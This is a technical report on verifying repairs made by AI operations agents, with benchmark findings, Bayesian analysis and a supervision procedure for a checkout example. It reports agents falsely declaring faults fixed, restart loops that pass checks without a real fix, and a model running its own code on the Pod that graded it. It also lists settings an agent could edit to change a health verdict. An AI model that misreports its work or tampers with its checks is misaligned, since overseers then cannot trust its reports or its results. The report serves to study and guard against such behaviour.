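Researchers who test operations agents also have to decide whether a repair worked. Their criteria have become stricter since AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025. The entries in the last column are inferences from each criterion, except for the restart loop, which Clark and colleagues describe.

| Benchmark | When a fault counts as fixed | What could still pass |
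|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | A service that runs but returns errors |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | A loop that restarts Pods until the alert clears |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy, judged by users' requests and the cluster's state | A repair that fails later |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptom disappears and stays away before the benchmark removes the fault | A repair that would have failed after the fault's 4 to 12 minutes |
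| Incident-Arena | Traffic stays within healthy limits for three minutes, and the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger | A fault that needs more time or a heavier load |

According to Clark and colleagues, the restart loop can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. An agent that restarted checkout's Pods until Argo CD reported Healthy could likewise leave the defect in place.

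SREGym also shows that agents still repaired between 22 and 62 per cent of the problems they had misdiagnosed. So the fact that checkout's timeouts have stopped doesn't prove that the pool size caused them.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, provide the most direct evidence on false claims of repair. They ran ten models on 20 tasks, 3,000 trials in all, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 59 per cent of its trials. Roughly 1,900 trials failed, and these counts overlap:

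- In 756 failures, the agent declared the repair finished while the service was still outside its healthy limits.
- In 782, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.
- On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the full repair in 595 trials. They declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 passed.

Even when agents had made every change in the reference solution, 41 per cent of trials failed. In some, the agent stopped before a queue had drained or a restart had finished, and in others it made a further change that undid the repair. Agents that made no further changes passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those that did. Part of this gap may be because agents keep editing when they see that something is still wrong.

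Fu and colleagues also built a version of one task that no agent could solve, because an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported the fault resolved. Each time, its test write to the database had happened to succeed before the fault returned. In the normal version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly. The false reports came from overconfidence after one successful check, so repeating the check over a minute would probably have prevented most of them.

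*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under a continuous stream of about 60 faults per run. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time, partly because the time limit was short and the budget was under $8 per run. As faults accumulated, one agent's incident reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per session but its number of actions hardly changed, so more reports from an agent aren't a sign of more repairs.

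A benchmark's own check can be faulty too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a check that applied the reference solution to the same system the agent had worked on and never removed it. If the agent was graded after the session ended, the check measured the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. Fu and colleagues guard against faulty checks by running each one twice. It must pass after a correct repair and fail when no repair has been made. A team can test a deployment check the same way, with one version known to work and one known to be broken.

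### How much a positive status is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a change worked once its status is positive:

```text
                               P(works) × P(positive | works)
P(works | positive) = ------------------------------------------------
                       P(works) × P(positive | works)
                         + P(fails) × P(positive | fails)
```

As an invented example, suppose that 80 per cent of an agent's changes work, and that 98 per cent of the working changes and 50 per cent of the failed ones get a positive status. The probability that a change with a positive status works is then 0.784 ÷ (0.784 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. The status raises the supervisor's confidence in the change by only 9 percentage points, because half of the failed changes also get a positive status.

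An agent might keep editing until the status is positive without fixing the underlying fault. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of a positive status, a failed change has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one in three attempts, and about a 94 per cent chance in four. The table uses 90 per cent for failed changes and keeps 98 per cent for working changes.

| Of 1,000 changes | Agent reads the status once | Agent edits until the status is positive |
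|---|---|---|
| Working changes with a positive status | 784 of 800 | 784 of 800 |
| Failed changes with a positive status | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Chance that a change with a positive status works | 89% | 81% |
| Chance that a change with a negative status works | 14% | 44% |

When the agent edits repeatedly, a positive status raises belief that the change worked by only about one percentage point, so the supervisor needs to know how many attempts the agent made and what it changed each time. This calculation does not apply if the later edits repair the fault, because more of the changes then work.

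A behavioural test can add much more evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of working changes pass it and only 10 per cent of failed ones do. After repeated editing and a positive status, a pass raises belief that the change worked from 81 to about 98 per cent. This assumes that the test and the status don't miss the same faults and that the agent can't change the test. If the agent could edit the test until 90 per cent of the remaining failed changes passed, belief would rise only to about 82 per cent.

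### Keeping the checks out of the agent's control

An agent shouldn't control the tests and health checks used to judge its change, or the rules that set which differences to ignore. Fu and colleagues enforce this in Incident-Arena by hiding the checks from agents and giving agents read-only access to metrics and logs. In an earlier version, Claude Opus 5 still got its own code to run on the Pod that graded it. Fu and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, which left out the instructions for submitting an answer.

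Most teams can separate the agent from its checks with ordinary review and permission rules:

- The agent proposes a change, and a person merges it. Davineni's system follows this rule, and an automated test verifies that its code can't merge anything.
- A second person approves any edit to the folders that contain tests, health scripts or Argo CD's and Flux's own configuration. Git hosts such as GitHub can require this approval.
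- The agent's account can read the cluster but not write to it, since Argo CD or Flux applies the merged commit.
- Another account runs the final tests and stores the results where the agent can't edit them.

Approval by folder isn't enough, because a Deployment's readiness probe is in the same file as its image tag. A script can compare the rendered manifests before and after the edit and ask for approval if any of these settings differ:

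| Where | Settings that can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Readiness probes, `minReadySeconds`, a replica count of 0 |
| Argo CD | `ignoreDifferences`, Lua health scripts, and the annotations that skip health checks or reconciliation |
| Flux | `wait`, `healthChecks`, `healthCheckExprs`, `suspend`, `ignoreFailures`, ignore rules |
| Terraform | `ignore_changes`, postconditions, check blocks |
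| Argo Rollouts and Flagger | Queries, thresholds and failure limits |

The Argo CD MCP server offers all its tools by default. Setting `MCP_READ_ONLY` to true turns off the five that create, update, delete or sync Applications or run actions on their objects. Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server* describes a similar read-only mode. Without it, Flux's patch tool can write to an object's status if the user's permissions allow this, so an agent with an administrator's account could set Ready to True itself. Read-only mode doesn't help if the agent can run `kubectl` with the same account, so the account needs narrow permissions too.

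Under these rules, an agent can still see the tests and run its own copy of them as often as it likes. Chauhan's results improved when the models got feedback. But the result that counts should come from the protected copy, preferably with some orders that the agent hasn't seen.

Sometimes a check is wrong and the agent is right to change it. The new check should then go into a separate commit, and the team should try it on a working version and a broken one before using it to judge the agent's other changes.

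### A procedure with three results

The procedure gives each of the six claims from the beginning of the report one of three results:

- **Confirmed:** Every required record is current and agrees with the claim.
- **Refuted:** At least one current record contradicts the claim.
- **Undetermined:** No current record contradicts the claim, but a required record is missing, out of date or incomplete.

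The whole change is refuted if any claim is refuted, and confirmed only if all six are confirmed. Otherwise it is undetermined. The steps are:

1. Before the agent starts, turn the request into a measurement. For checkout, this could be that at least 99.9 per cent of payments finish within five seconds at 270 payments per second. Record the current failure rate and the health of each object.
2. Review the proposed edit, including any change to the settings in the table above.
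3. Once the reconcilers have run, collect their records with an account that the agent doesn't control. Apply the freshness test, and compare the intended content with the live content.
4. For Terraform, run a second plan and ask the cloud provider for current and pending values.
5. Run the behavioural test with enough requests and a realistic load. The agent makes no further edits until it ends.
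6. Give each claim a result and attach the records.

| Source | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Cluster name; the Deployment's generation and observed generation; numbers of updated and available Pods; each Pod's `imageID` and start time; the live ConfigMap |
| Argo CD | Sync status and revision; operation phase, revision and finish time; health and the time of its last change; each object's sync status and health; active ignore rules |
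| Flux Kustomization | Ready's value, reason and observed generation; attempted and applied revisions; `lastHandledReconcileAt`; `suspend`; which health checks are on |
| Flux HelmRelease | Ready, Released, TestSuccess and Remediated; chart version; digest of the values |
| Terraform | The resources in the state before the plan; the command and its options; exit code; result for each planned change; warnings; exit code of the second plan |
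| Cloud provider | Current values, pending values and the object's status |
| Behavioural test | The test's own revision; time, load and number of requests; failures of every kind; response times; the result for the old version |

If a record is still missing when the time limit runs out, the result stays undetermined and a person takes over. A person must also decide how to respond to a refuted claim, because undoing a change can do more harm than repairing it, for instance after a database migration. A confirmed result applies only until someone changes one of the objects it covers.

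### Checkout on three dates

On Tuesday afternoon, the agent reports that it has fixed the timeouts. Argo CD shows Synced and Healthy, and Terraform has printed "Apply complete". The supervisor runs the procedure, including the load test on a copy of checkout with the database's current limit of 200 connections.

| Claim | Evidence on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The intended edit is in the desired state | The files contain a pool size of 50, version 1.8.3 and the class `db.t3.medium`, and checkout uses this ConfigMap | Confirmed |
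| 2. The reconcilers read it | Argo CD's sync revision contains the edit, and Terraform ran on the edited file with the right state | Confirmed |
| 3. They applied all of it | The live ConfigMap and Deployment match the files, and AWS lists the new class as pending | Confirmed |
| 4. The platform finished the rollout | All 6 Pods run 1.8.3 and started after the ConfigMap changed, but the database is still a `db.t3.small` | Refuted |
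| 5. Payments no longer time out | At 270 payments per second, the database refuses connections and payments fail | Refuted |
| 6. The improvement lasts | No busy evening has passed since the change | Undetermined |

The claim that the change as a whole worked is false, although the status from all three tools was accurate. The shop doesn't want to restart the database during the week, so the agent sets the connection pools back to 10 and somebody restarts the Pods. Some payments still time out that Friday, but checkout no longer uses up the connections that other programs need.

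AWS enlarges the database early on Sunday. The agent then proposes a pool size of 50 again, and the supervisor repeats the whole procedure because this is a new commit. AWS now reports `db.t3.medium` with nothing pending, `SHOW max_connections` returns 400, and the second Terraform plan has no changes. The restarted Pods have the new pool size. On a copy with the same limit, the load test passes with 270 connections open. These results confirm the first five claims for six Pods at that load, but the sixth is still undetermined.

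If traffic reaches its usual level on the following Friday and the target is met, the sixth claim is confirmed up to that date. If a holiday halves the traffic, the claim stays undetermined for another week, even if no payment times out.
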